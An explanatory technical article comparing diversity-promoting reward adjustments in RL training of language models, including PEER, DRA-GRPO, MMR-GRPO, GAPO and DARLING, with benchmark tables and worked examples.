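The upper rows of the table are probably optimistic for real conversations. In Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison, different ideas for the same prompt typically had a similarity of about 0.7, though PEER's encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, may give higher or lower values. Two replies with the same idea also rarely reach a similarity of 1. If their similarity is 0.9, and that of replies with different ideas is 0.7, the bar in large groups is 1.7/1.9, or 89%. On UnifiReward's scale, a kind of reply worth 2.5 points would then lose to one worth 3. The reweighting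 protects answers that score nearly as high as the best one, but gives little help to those that score clearly lower.

Inverse probability scaling protects rare answers much more strongly than PEER does, because its scaled reward keeps rising as an answer becomes rarer, up to a set limit. PEER's group factor stays between 1 and 2 as long as similarities are not negative, so rarity can at most double a reply's reward relative to a common one. This narrow range makes sense with an unreliable reward model, because it limits how much a strange reply that UnifiReward overrates can gain from being rare.

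Researchers on evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying and altering the best ones, have worked on the same problem since the late 1980s. In the form given in *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015), their method, fitness sharing, divides each candidate's score by the sum of its similarities to the whole population. When there are two unrelated kinds of candidate, that sum is the number of candidates of the same kind, so fitness sharing acts like inverse probability scaling. PEER is milder because of the 1 in its formula.

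In fitness sharing, candidates also commonly share fitness only if they are within a set distance of each other, according to *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018). PEER has no such cut-off, so a reply with a new idea is still penalised for the similarity that comes from answering the same message. Treating similarities below, say, 0.75 as zero would remove that penalty but add another constant to tune. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* warns that the sharing function needs careful adjustment because it links two unrelated scales, score and distance.

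### Why the rewards must not be negative

When scores are negative, the formula favours more redundant replies, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 raises it towards zero. A reply worth −1 becomes −0.56 if its mean similarity to the group is 0.8, but −0.67 if the similarity is 0.5.

PEER avoids the problem because UnifiReward's scale starts at 0. The same formula would have the problem with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, since those models often give negative scores. Adding a constant to every score would fix the sign but, as with inverse probability scaling, would also change the ratios between rewards. For example, adding 10 to scores of 2.5 and 3.0 raises their ratio from 0.83 to 0.96, and the weaker reply then survives in large groups even when c is 0.9.

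Another option is to add a variety term to the reward, as *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (2026) does for a system for schoolchildren learning English. Its training method samples several whole conversations with a simulated user. At the first turn, a reply loses reward for sharing wording with the first replies in the other conversations. At later turns, a separate term discourages repetition within the conversation. Each term has its own weight, which the developers can change between phases of training.

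Addition works with negative scores and lets developers set the strength of each term directly, but it gives a worthless reply credit for being unusual. PEER's division acts as a mild quality gate, because a reply with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however original it is.

### What the ablation found

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of PEER: one trained with supervised fine-tuning only, one that added reinforcement learning with UnifiReward, and one that also added the reweighting. They also tested the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, once with a plain request to be an empathetic companion and once with the structured prompt that sets out the three reasoning steps.

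The evaluation uses two benchmarks in which language models play people seeking support. ESC-Eval has 656 scenarios of five rounds each, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score the dialogues on six qualities. SAGE has 100 scenarios of up to 20 rounds, with the same two models playing the seekers. The seeker's emotional score goes up or down after each round, and the conversation succeeds if the score passes 100 and fails if it drops below 10.

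| Measure | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, structured prompt | SFT | RL | RL with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-Eval diversity | 77.35 | 61.32 | 62.61 | 67.87 | 78.45 |
| ESC-Eval human-likeness | 66.98 | 86.41 | 65.43 | 86.49 | 87.17 |
| ESC-Eval safety | 98.78 | 93.28 | 87.48 | 96.28 | 91.64 |
| ESC-Eval average of six | 84.24 | 83.81 | 73.96 | 86.56 | 88.88 |
| SAGE successes (%) | 41.5 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
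| SAGE failures (%) | 16.5 | 19.0 | 47.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

The reweighting raised the diversity score by nearly 11 points, a statistically significant gain. Quality did not fall, as the average of the other five ESC-Eval scores went from 90.3 to 91.0. On SAGE, the reweighting hardly changed the number of successes but cut failures by two thirds. A plausible reason is that a simulated seeker loses patience with a supporter who keeps making the same point, though the benchmark does not test this.

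The ablation supports the researchers' claim that reweighting counteracts a loss of diversity, but not their claim that reinforcement learning tends to cause one. Reinforcement learning without reweighting scored 67.87 on diversity, above the fine-tuned model's 62.61. The large drop came before any training, when switching the untuned model from the plain prompt to the structured one lowered its score by 16 points. Three other open models also lost between 4 and 29 points with the structured prompt. That prompt asks for short replies, which leave less room for varied sentence forms and suggestions. The final PEER model was about as diverse as the untuned model with the plain prompt, and its replies sounded much more human.

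An earlier revision of the paper credited the personality-based rewriting of the training data with protecting diversity. The latest version credits the reweighting, which fits the ablation better because the last two columns differ only in the reweighting.

The diversity score also measures only variety within one conversation, which the history factor targets. The judges give a dialogue the lowest mark if the supporter uses one sentence pattern throughout or keeps giving advice from the same angle, and the highest for varied forms and several independent lines of advice. The score does not measure whether a second seeker with the same problem would get different help, or whether a user who pressed "regenerate" would get a different reply. The ablation switched both factors on together, so the contribution of the group factor is unknown.

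The latest version of the paper adds Self-BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words. Lower scores mean more varied replies. The score was 0.158 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.156 after reinforcement learning and 0.151 with the reweighting. This is consistent with the earlier results, but the reweighting lowered the score by only 3%. Word overlap is also poor evidence of how varied the ideas are, as the Olmo 3 story prompts showed.

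Human annotators marked 200 ESC-Eval samples by the same criteria, and the researchers considered the language models' accuracy acceptable. Three annotators also compared PEER's replies with those of GPT-4o, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL in 200 cases, and PEER performed competitively. That comparison did not include the version of PEER without reweighting, so the evidence for reweighting comes from automatic scores.

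### Does training for quality make support more repetitive?

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured repetition without relying on a judge's impression. They trained a tagger to label each sentence with the ten empathy tactics, then calculated "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one of the supporter's turns reappears in their next turn. Stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Users were somewhat less willing to return to supporters with high stickiness.

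The researchers then trained two small Qwen3 models with GRPO. The quality reward came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to more than 36,000 preferences between counselling replies. Some runs also rewarded variety, in the form of uncertainty over each token, different tactics from the previous turn, or many tactics within one reply. The researchers call the methods that reward tactics MINT. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 4-billion-parameter model. A language model scored empathy on a five-point scale.

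| Training | Stickiness | Tactics per reply | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 / 0.57 | 4.5 / 4.7 | 3.60 / 3.75 |
| Quality reward only | 0.65 / 0.67 | 6.4 / 6.6 | 4.42 / 4.62 |
| Quality and token entropy | 0.63 / 0.57 | 5.9 / 5.6 | 4.38 / 4.58 |
| Quality and change of tactics | 0.51 / 0.42 | 5.0 / 4.7 | 4.54 / 4.67 |
| Quality and breadth within a reply | 0.86 / 0.86 | 8.6 / 8.8 | 3.56 / 3.49 |

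Training for quality alone increased the models' measured stickiness, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict, but much of the increase may come from longer replies that use more tactics, and little from a stronger habit of repeating the last turn. Replies grew from about 70 words to about 200 and used more tactics each. If replies contain 6.4 of the ten tactics on average, a tactic picked at random has a 64% chance of being in a given reply, whatever the previous turn contained. That almost equals the measured stickiness of 0.65.

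By the same calculation, rewarding a change of tactics had a real effect on the larger model. With 4.7 tactics per reply, chance alone would produce a stickiness of at least 0.47, but the model's was 0.42. Its empathy score was also slightly higher than with the quality reward alone. The reward for breadth filled every reply with nearly all the tactics, so consecutive replies used almost the same ones, and empathy scores fell below those of the untrained models.

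These results suggest that PEER's history factor may overlook much of the repetition that seekers notice. Zhan and colleagues also compared consecutive turns with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Human supporters scored 0.87 and the language models 0.86, although the models reused tactics about twice as often. PEER instead compares embeddings of whole replies, but this has a similar weakness. If a supporter validates, reassures and advises in every turn while the subject moves from work to family to sleep, the embeddings will differ because the subjects do. Conversely, a useful new question about the seeker's job may look redundant if the whole conversation is about that job.

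MINT's tactic labels avoid this, but they need a trained tagger that makes mistakes, and they exist only for empathic talk. PEER's formula needs only a general sentence encoder. PEER's test was also more realistic in one respect, because the model had to continue conversations that its own earlier replies had shaped. Zhan and colleagues generated each reply from a history written by people, so they did not test whether the variety lasts over a whole conversation.

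### Safety and seekers in crisis

The reweighting lowered one ESC-Eval score, safety. Reinforcement learning raised it from 87.48 to 96.28, and adding the reweighting reduced it to 91.64. The judges' criteria for safety include tact, respect for privacy and attention to signs of danger as well as harmful advice, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model gave dangerous replies.

The latest version of the paper includes a separate test on 190 messages in English and Chinese. In 104 the seeker discloses a crisis, in 56 they ask for something harmful (such as methods of self-harm or ways to retaliate against someone), and in 30 they demand a diagnosis or advice on medication. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the replies of three models, all using the structured prompt.

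| Model | Replies with harmful material | Replies that stepped into a clinical role | Crisis replies that pointed to outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| PEER, SFT only | 0% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| PEER, RL with reweighting | 0% | 0% | 30.8% |

None of the 570 replies contained harmful material, and only two took on a clinical role. The models did worse at mentioning outside help in a crisis, which could be a professional, a hotline or someone the seeker trusts (last column). The version with supervised fine-tuning alone did best, but mentioned such help in only 42 of 104 crises. The final PEER model did so in 32, three times as often as the untuned model. The percentages for the supervised version and the final model each have a standard error of nearly five points, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

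A penalty for repetition could plausibly cause such a decline. The right reply to someone in danger is much the same every time, and it may need repeating if the person ignores it. If all four replies in a group mention a hotline, they become more similar to one another, and a reply that left it out could gain from being different. The test can't show whether this happened, because it did not include the model trained with reinforcement learning but without the reweighting. The length-based τ doesn't prevent this, since a sentence that names a hotline is long enough to receive nearly the full penalty. A developer could exempt crisis messages from the reweighting, or make the reward for a referral large enough to outweigh it.

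PEER's paper cites DRA-GRPO, which applies a similar penalty to training in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

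## Redundancy penalties in mathematics training: DRA-GRPO and MMR-GRPO

When answers can be checked automatically, a redundancy penalty doesn't have to rely on a judge as fallible as PEER's. But the check gives every correct solution the same reward, whatever method it uses. In *DRA-GRPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare this to a teacher who gives full marks for every right answer and overlooks how the students got there.

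For more than 80% of prompts, they also found no statistically significant correlation between how much two solutions differed in meaning and how much their rewards differed. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because a group of six solutions, the size they trained with, gives only 15 pairs to compare.

### DRA-GRPO: adding up the similarities

DRA (diversity-aware reward adjustment) divides each solution's reward by one plus the sum of its embedding similarities to the rest of the group:

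R̃ᵢ = Rᵢ / (1 + Σ s(i, j)), summed over all j other than i

GRPO then calculates advantages from the adjusted rewards.

Chen and colleagues derive the sum from submodular mutual information. A submodular function gives a value to a set of items, with diminishing returns. One example is the number of different methods in a set of solutions, since a new solution is less likely to add a method when the set is already large. The mutual information between two sets is the sum of their separate values minus the value of both together, so it measures their overlap. Chen and colleagues use a function called graph cut, for which the overlap between one solution and the rest is the sum of their similarities. This sum does not have diminishing returns, because a fifth near-copy adds as much to it as the first did.

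Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and writes four solutions. Two of them pair numbers from opposite ends (1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on) and reach 5,050 in slightly different words. The third multiplies the average, 50.5, by 100 and gets the same answer. The fourth pairs the numbers but makes a mistake and gets 5,000. The encoder gives the two correct pairing solutions a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Each has a similarity of 0.8 to the wrong solution, and the averaging solution has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others. DRA lowers the reward of each correct pairing solution from 1 to 0.30 and that of the averaging solution from 1 to 0.36. The wrong solution's reward stays at 0.

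### Is this inverse propensity scoring?

In the version published in 2026, Chen and colleagues describe DRA as a form of inverse propensity scoring, a statistical technique for samples that over-represent some groups. If a survey is twice as likely to reach retired people as workers, each retired person's answer gets half the weight of a worker's. In reinforcement learning, the over-represented items are the solutions the policy writes most often.

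The claim is exactly right in the ideal case where pairs of solutions have a similarity of 1 if they use the same method and 0 otherwise. A solution whose method appears n times then has its reward divided by n. This gives the same advantages as inverse probability scaling, because GRPO's normalisation removes any constant factor.

Real encoders give fairly high similarities to any two solutions of the same problem, which makes the correction much weaker. Take a group of six correct solutions, five of which are copies of each other. Exact scaling would give the odd one out five times the reward of each copy. With DRA, the ratio is (5 + c)/(1 + 5c), where c is the similarity between the odd one out and a copy. The ratio is 5 when c is 0, 1.4 when c is 0.6, and 1.16 when c is 0.8. DRA therefore adjusts rewards in the same direction as inverse propensity scoring, but usually by much less. Its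 correction is still stronger than that of PEER, which uses the mean similarity instead of the sum.

### What DRA-GRPO achieved

Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 7,000 mathematics problems. Training took about 12.5 hours on four graphics processors and cost about $55. The penalty added about 6% to the time per step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. All the models have 1.5 billion parameters, and the average covers five benchmarks.

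| Model | Training samples | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 28.8 | 62.9 | 48.9 |
| Still-3 | 30,000 | 32.5 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 7,000 | 46.7 | 72.5 | 56.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 40,000 | 43.1 | 73.6 | 57.0 |
| GRPO | 7,000 | 30.0 | 72.5 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with DRA | 7,000 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 56.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 7,000 | 33.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| Dr. GRPO with DRA | 7,000 | 36.7 | 85.0 | 58.2 |

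The last four rows are the ablation, since each pair differs only in the penalty. DRA added 1.9 points to GRPO and 2.2 to Dr. GRPO. Almost all of the gain over GRPO comes from two more correct answers on AIME24, which has 30 problems, and one more on AMC23, which has 40. The gain over Dr. GRPO is a little broader, as it includes 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on OlympiadBench, which are larger sets. Showing that the penalty improves accuracy would require repeated runs or many attempts per problem.

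### MMR-GRPO: comparing with the nearest earlier pick

*MMR-GRPO* (Wei and Huang, 2026) borrows a rule from search engines called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998. The most relevant documents for a query may be near-copies of one another, and a reader gains little from the second copy. To avoid this repetition, MMR picks the most relevant document first, then repeatedly picks the one that best balances relevance with difference from those already picked.

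MMR-GRPO replaces relevance with reward. The solution with the highest reward keeps that reward, and each later one gets

λ · reward − (1 − λ) · (its highest similarity to any solution already picked)

The weight λ is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when all the rewards are equal and rises as they spread out, so the penalty matters most when the rewards differ least. The rule depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies d by ten, although Wei and Huang call it scale-invariant.

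In the example, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so d is 0.43 and λ is 0.61. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The three correct solutions tie for the highest reward. Software normally resolves a tie by taking whichever comes first, here a pairing solution, which keeps its reward of 1.
2. The averaging solution scores 0.61 − 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.37. The other correct pairing solution scores 0.61 − 0.39 × 0.9 = 0.25, and the wrong one scores −0.39 × 0.8 = −0.31. The averaging solution is the next pick.
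3. The remaining correct solution is still closest to the first pick, so its score stays at 0.25, and it comes next.
4. The wrong solution ends with −0.31.

The largest gap is between the first pick and everything else, because only the first pick's reward is neither multiplied by λ nor reduced by the penalty. If the averaging solution had been picked first, it would have received the reward of 1. Over many groups, the effect of order evens out and leaves a mild preference for the unusual method, but each update depends heavily on chance. Rewards with more components, such as one for format, would produce fewer ties.

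### How much training time did MMR save?

Wei and Huang trained three reasoning models on mathematics with three algorithms: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, again with six solutions per group. DAPO is a variant that can use dynamic sampling, which discards groups with similar rewards and generates new ones, but makes each step several times slower. They recorded the step at which each run reached its best average accuracy on five benchmarks.

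The headline figures for MMR-GRPO are 47.9% fewer steps and 70.2% less time. They compare the average of 12 ordinary runs with the average of nine MMR runs, but three of the 12 are slow runs with dynamic sampling that have no MMR counterpart. Across the nine matched pairs, MMR reduces total steps by 55% (from 2,200 to 1,000) and total time by 58% (from 171 hours to 72).

| Model | Algorithm | Best step: without MMR | With MMR | Accuracy: without MMR | With MMR |
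|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GRPO | 100 | 100 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 150 | 100 | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| | DAPO | 200 | 170 | 55.5% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 7B | GRPO | 350 | 150 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 300 | 50 | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| | DAPO | 200 | 100 | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 350 | 50 | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 300 | 100 | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| | DAPO | 250 | 180 | 64.5% | 64.6% |

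Accuracy hardly changed in any pair, which makes the best step an unreliable measure of speed. Once accuracy levels off, a difference of a tenth of a point can move the peak by hundreds of steps. In Wei and Huang's test of fixed values of λ, for example, the best steps for the GRPO version were 150, 150, 200, 50 and 100 as λ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, with no visible pattern. The number of steps needed to reach a set accuracy would be a better measure. MMR was never slower in these nine pairs, so it probably speeds up training, but by how much is uncertain.

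### GAPO: counting answers

GAPO (Group-Aware Policy Optimization) needs no encoder. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2025), count how often each answer occurs in the group. If a prompt has L valid answers and an answer makes up a share f of the valid responses, its reward is

1 − (f − 1/L)

An invalid response gets −1. When there are eight valid answers, an answer that makes up half the group gets 0.625, and one that appears once in 32 responses gets 1.09.

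The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to pick one item from a list. They used groups of 32 and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on ten lists of eight items from other categories, with 100 requests per list.

| List | Qwen 32B before: two most common items | After GAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | 100%, 0% | 22%, 22% |
| Musical instruments | 94%, 6% | 22%, 20% |
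| Colours | 92%, 8% | 25%, 25% |
| Languages | 96%, 3% | 32%, 25% |

An even split would give each item 12.5%, although in 100 draws the most frequent item would typically reach about 17% by chance. Anschel and colleagues measured the distance from an even split with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A model that always names the same item scores 0.50 on this measure. The average over the ten lists fell from 0.43 to 0.06 for the larger model and from 0.31 to 0.09 for the smaller one.

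The effect carried over to prompts without a list. When the researchers asked 500 times for an item such as a city or a celebrity, the larger model's average number of different answers rose from 24 to 147. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller model on all the valid items also made its choices from lists more even, but that model then gave only three different answers to 500 open requests, compared with 112 after GAPO. In eight kinds of creative writing, the larger model's mean embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41.

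The effect on quality is less certain. On subsets of about 200 problems, most benchmark scores rose or fell by two or three points. On school-level arithmetic, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict scoring but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under scoring that ignores the answer's format. Anschel and colleagues measured coherence by accuracy in mathematics and had no one judge the stories or jokes.

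### The three penalties on one group

The next table gives the advantages each method would assign to the four solutions for the sum from 1 to 100, using GRPO's usual normalisation.

| Solution | GRPO | DRA | MMR | GAPO, counting final answers | GAPO, counting methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | +0.58 | +0.44 | +1.44 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Pairing, reworded | +0.58 | +0.44 | −0.16 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
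| Averaging | +0.58 | +0.83 | +0.09 | +0.58 | +0.83 |
| Pairing, with a slip | −1.73 | −1.71 | −1.37 | −1.73 | −1.71 |

DRA reinforces every correct solution, the unusual one most. MMR suppresses the reworded copy even though it is correct, and gives most of the credit to whichever solution it picked first. GAPO changes nothing when it counts final answers, because the problem has only one valid answer. It could favour the averaging solution only if somebody labelled the solutions by method, in which case it happens to match DRA to two decimal places.

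### Varied policies or better learning signals?

A redundancy penalty could leave the trained model with a wider range of methods, or it could make each training step more informative but have little lasting effect on variety. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but no measure of how varied the trained model's solutions are. Wei and Huang report pass@k for up to 16 attempts, and the curves are nearly the same with and without MMR. They take this as evidence that MMR does no harm, but it also suggests that MMR did not usefully widen the model's range of methods.

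A diversity term does change the learning signal. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards, and the term makes those rewards differ again, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows. Wei and Huang describe the problem this avoids, an "exploitation trap" created by repeated training on similar solutions.

This signal isn't always a good one. If the fourth solution in the example had also been correct, DRA's adjusted rewards would range only from 0.30 to 0.36, but dividing by the standard deviation would turn them into advantages of +1.71 for the averaging solution and between −0.29 and −0.71 for the pairing ones. Training would then make three correct solutions less likely, though with Dr. GRPO the updates would be tiny. If all four were wrong, DRA would leave every reward at zero, while MMR would give the first solution an advantage of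 +1.65 only because of its position. Neither paper includes a control with random penalties of the same size, which would show whether the penalties need to reflect similarity or whether any variation in the rewards would work.

Two other studies did track variety while training models to reason. *ReCo* (2026) shows that a small mathematics model's solutions shared more and more wording during GRPO. Its reweighting of whole responses and single tokens produced more varied solutions and higher pass@k. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) counted unique proofs at each training step. With an extra reward for improbable correct proofs, the number fell at first and later recovered, while in the other runs it only declined. Success over many attempts also improved with the extra reward. Variety and better training can evidently go together in mathematics, but the results for DRA and MMR don't show whether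 they did with those methods.

### A problem with the group mean

All these penalties make a response's reward depend on the rest of its group, and GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. Anschel and colleagues argue that GAPO's gradient estimate remains unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the policy's parameters. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the estimate can be biased even when the formula doesn't contain those parameters.

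The problem is easiest to see with two responses that each earn a bonus for differing from the other. The bonus is the same for both, so it raises the mean by exactly as much as it raises each reward, and subtracting the mean removes it. In larger groups, a response that differs from the others also raises their bonuses, and GRPO counts that against it. Gao and colleagues show that a symmetric pairwise bonus keeps only

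(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

of its proper weight in a group of K responses. That is a third for groups of four, 40% for groups of six and 48% for groups of 32. It never reaches half.

Weakening the bonus does little harm for GAPO's lists, because all the valid items are equally good and even a weakened bonus leads to an even split. It does matter when the right proportions are uneven. Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as a country's population. The squared error was 0.20 before training and 0.21 after normalised GRPO with groups of four. With their own estimator, Team-GRPO, it fell to 0.07. Team-GRPO credits each response with the change it makes to the whole group's mean reward, and it needs no extra model calls for pairwise similarities.

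DRA may also be only mildly affected. In the ideal case where similarities are 1 or 0, it splits one point among the solutions that share a method. For such rewards, Gao and colleagues calculate that GRPO reaches the best possible result in groups of four or eight, but only 61% of it in groups of two. They don't give a figure for DRA with graded similarities.

### What carries over to learned rewards

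With a reward model, the benefit for groups with equal rewards mostly disappears, because learned scores are rarely equal. GAPO's formula doesn't carry over directly either. Anschel and colleagues note that it assumes equally valid answers, whereas a reward model is meant to rank them.

Learned scores also remove a safeguard from MMR. With rewards of 1 and 0, a λ of at least 0.5 keeps wrong solutions from ranking above correct ones, as long as similarities lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of the friend who lost her job, suppose the reply about severance pay had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60. MMR would still rank it above two dinner replies that scored 0.72, because it differs more from the first pick. If a reward model's scores varied by several points within a group, λ would be close to 1 and the penalty would almost vanish, so a developer would have to rescale the scores first.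 DRA, like PEER, needs scores that are never negative, and it would protect a weak but unusual reply more strongly than PEER would.

The distortion from the group mean does carry over, as Gao and colleagues found when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model on real users' prompts. They multiplied each response's quality score by one plus twice its mean embedding distance from the rest of its group. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. After GRPO with this reward, it gave only 2.65 when trained in groups of two and 3.51 in groups of eight, even though the reward favoured variety. With Team-GRPO, it gave about 4.55 for either group size. But Team-GRPO improved quality less, raising the average score of a single response from 7.58 to between 8.5 and 8.7, compared with about 9.05 after GRPO.

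## Combining quality and variety in one reward: DARLING and DQO

The central idea of DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) is to multiply quality by variety, as Gao and colleagues did in that experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Meta introduced the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. It cuts the reward of a redundant response much more severely than Gao and colleagues' version does, and it measures variety with a trained classifier.

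### How DARLING scores variety

The classifier labels a pair of responses as equivalent or different in meaning. Its training data came from NoveltyBench, a benchmark for which people judged pairs of responses to 1,100 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 100. It matched the human label 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did.

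Mathematics required a second classifier, trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B, which marked two solutions as different if they used different strategies or differed in a crucial step. The classifier agreed with those labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples. No mathematician checked the labels, so this figure measures only agreement with another language model.

DARLING scores a response's variety as the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug". Each of those differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the other two score 1. DARLING multiplies this score by the reward model's score. It then subtracts the group's mean from the product, as GRPO does with its rewards, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

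### Multiply or add?

Li and colleagues chose multiplication because the quality and variety scores have different scales. If a developer adds them, the score with the larger range dominates the total, so addition requires rescaling the scores and choosing a weight.

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the earlier prompt about the friend who lost her job. Six suggest dinner, one suggests checking her severance pay, and one suggests telling her she must have deserved it.

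| Reply | Quality | Variety | Product | Advantage | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner (six replies) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Severance pay | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.42 | 1.70 | +0.52 |
| She deserved it | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 1.20 | +0.02 |

Both formulas strongly reinforce the good rare reply. The sum also slightly reinforces the insult, because the insult gets a full point for being unique. The product suppresses it, but only narrowly, and would have reinforced it too if the reward model had scored it 0.3. If the sum had given variety half the weight, the insult's advantage would have been −0.24, so with a well-chosen weight, the sum can be safer than the product.

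The product is risky because it favours rarity so strongly. When seven of eight replies are equivalent, each receives only a seventh of its quality score, while the odd one receives its full score. By the reasoning applied to PEER, a second kind of reply then survives training without a KL penalty if it scores more than a seventh as much as the common kind. With PEER's similarity division, it must score at least half as much. The product fully excludes a rare response only when its score is exactly zero, as it is for a wrong answer in mathematics. As with PEER, negative scores would reverse the effect.

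One way to limit the damage is to multiply the advantage and leave the reward unchanged. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for image generators in *GARDO*. They amplify the advantage only for images that are both high-quality and unusual, and they never change its sign, so a bad image gets no benefit from being unusual.

Li and colleagues found little difference between multiplying the quality and variety scores and adding them. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model each way, standardising both scores before adding them. On NoveltyBench, the model gave 5.49 distinct answers in ten attempts when trained with the product and 5.23 when trained with the sum. Each formula did better on one of two quality tests. The main practical reason to use the product is that it has no weight to tune.

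### Results on open-ended prompts

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, using groups of eight responses, a learned reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.001. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard also compares responses with a baseline, here on creative writing. GPT-4o was the judge for both. The table includes GRPO with *Rewarding the Unlikely*'s extra reward for improbable responses, and DivPO, an earlier method from the same group at Meta.

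| Model and training | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| GRPO, reward for improbable responses | 45.6% | 59.5% | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING, with division by standard deviation | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
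| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| GRPO, reward for improbable responses | 69.5% | 84.2% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

Ordinary GRPO removed well over half of the smaller model's distinct answers. This run used a learned reward, so it provides some of the evidence missing from the Olmo checkpoints. DARLING preserved the smaller model's variety and increased the larger model's by 44%.

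Much of DARLING's gain in quality over GRPO comes from leaving out the division by the standard deviation. That change alone raised GRPO's score on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the way to DARLING's score, and it accounts for nearly all of the difference on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding variety makes the model explore more and so write better responses, but variety explains less of the gain than the headline comparison suggests. Leaving out the division also greatly increased variety once the reward included it, since DARLING with the division produced only 3.35 distinct answers. Li and colleagues explain that a learned reward is noisy, and that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise.

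DARLING's lead was larger on EQ-Bench, a set of creative-writing prompts judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller model was rated 905, compared with 659 for ordinary GRPO, and its best marks were for originality and avoiding cliché. There is no EQ-Bench result for GRPO without the division, so the source of the gain is unclear.

NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers also needs some caution, because the classifier that produces it was trained on the same human judgements as DARLING's. If both classifiers count the same superficial differences as new ideas, a policy trained with DARLING's classifier will score well on NoveltyBench.

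DARLING did better than the similar reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where GRPO lowered the number of distinct answers. DARLING gives a completely redundant response no reward, while Gao and colleagues' formula gave it the full quality score. The experiments also used different models and measures of variety, so the formula may explain only part of the difference.

Gao and colleagues prove that with such quality-weighted rewards, adjusting the weight on variety can't fully correct GRPO's bias at any group size. In groups of two, a larger weight makes the bias worse. It can't help two equally good but different responses, because both have zero advantage, and it widens the gap between a better response and a worse one if the two differ. In their calculations, the best weight recovered only 11% of the achievable objective in groups of two, but 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups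 of eight.

### Mathematics, and the test against word overlap

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems with a verifiable reward. They averaged the results over four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | DARLING | Pass@128: before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 23.4% | 26.9% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
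| 14 billion parameters | 32.2% | 36.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

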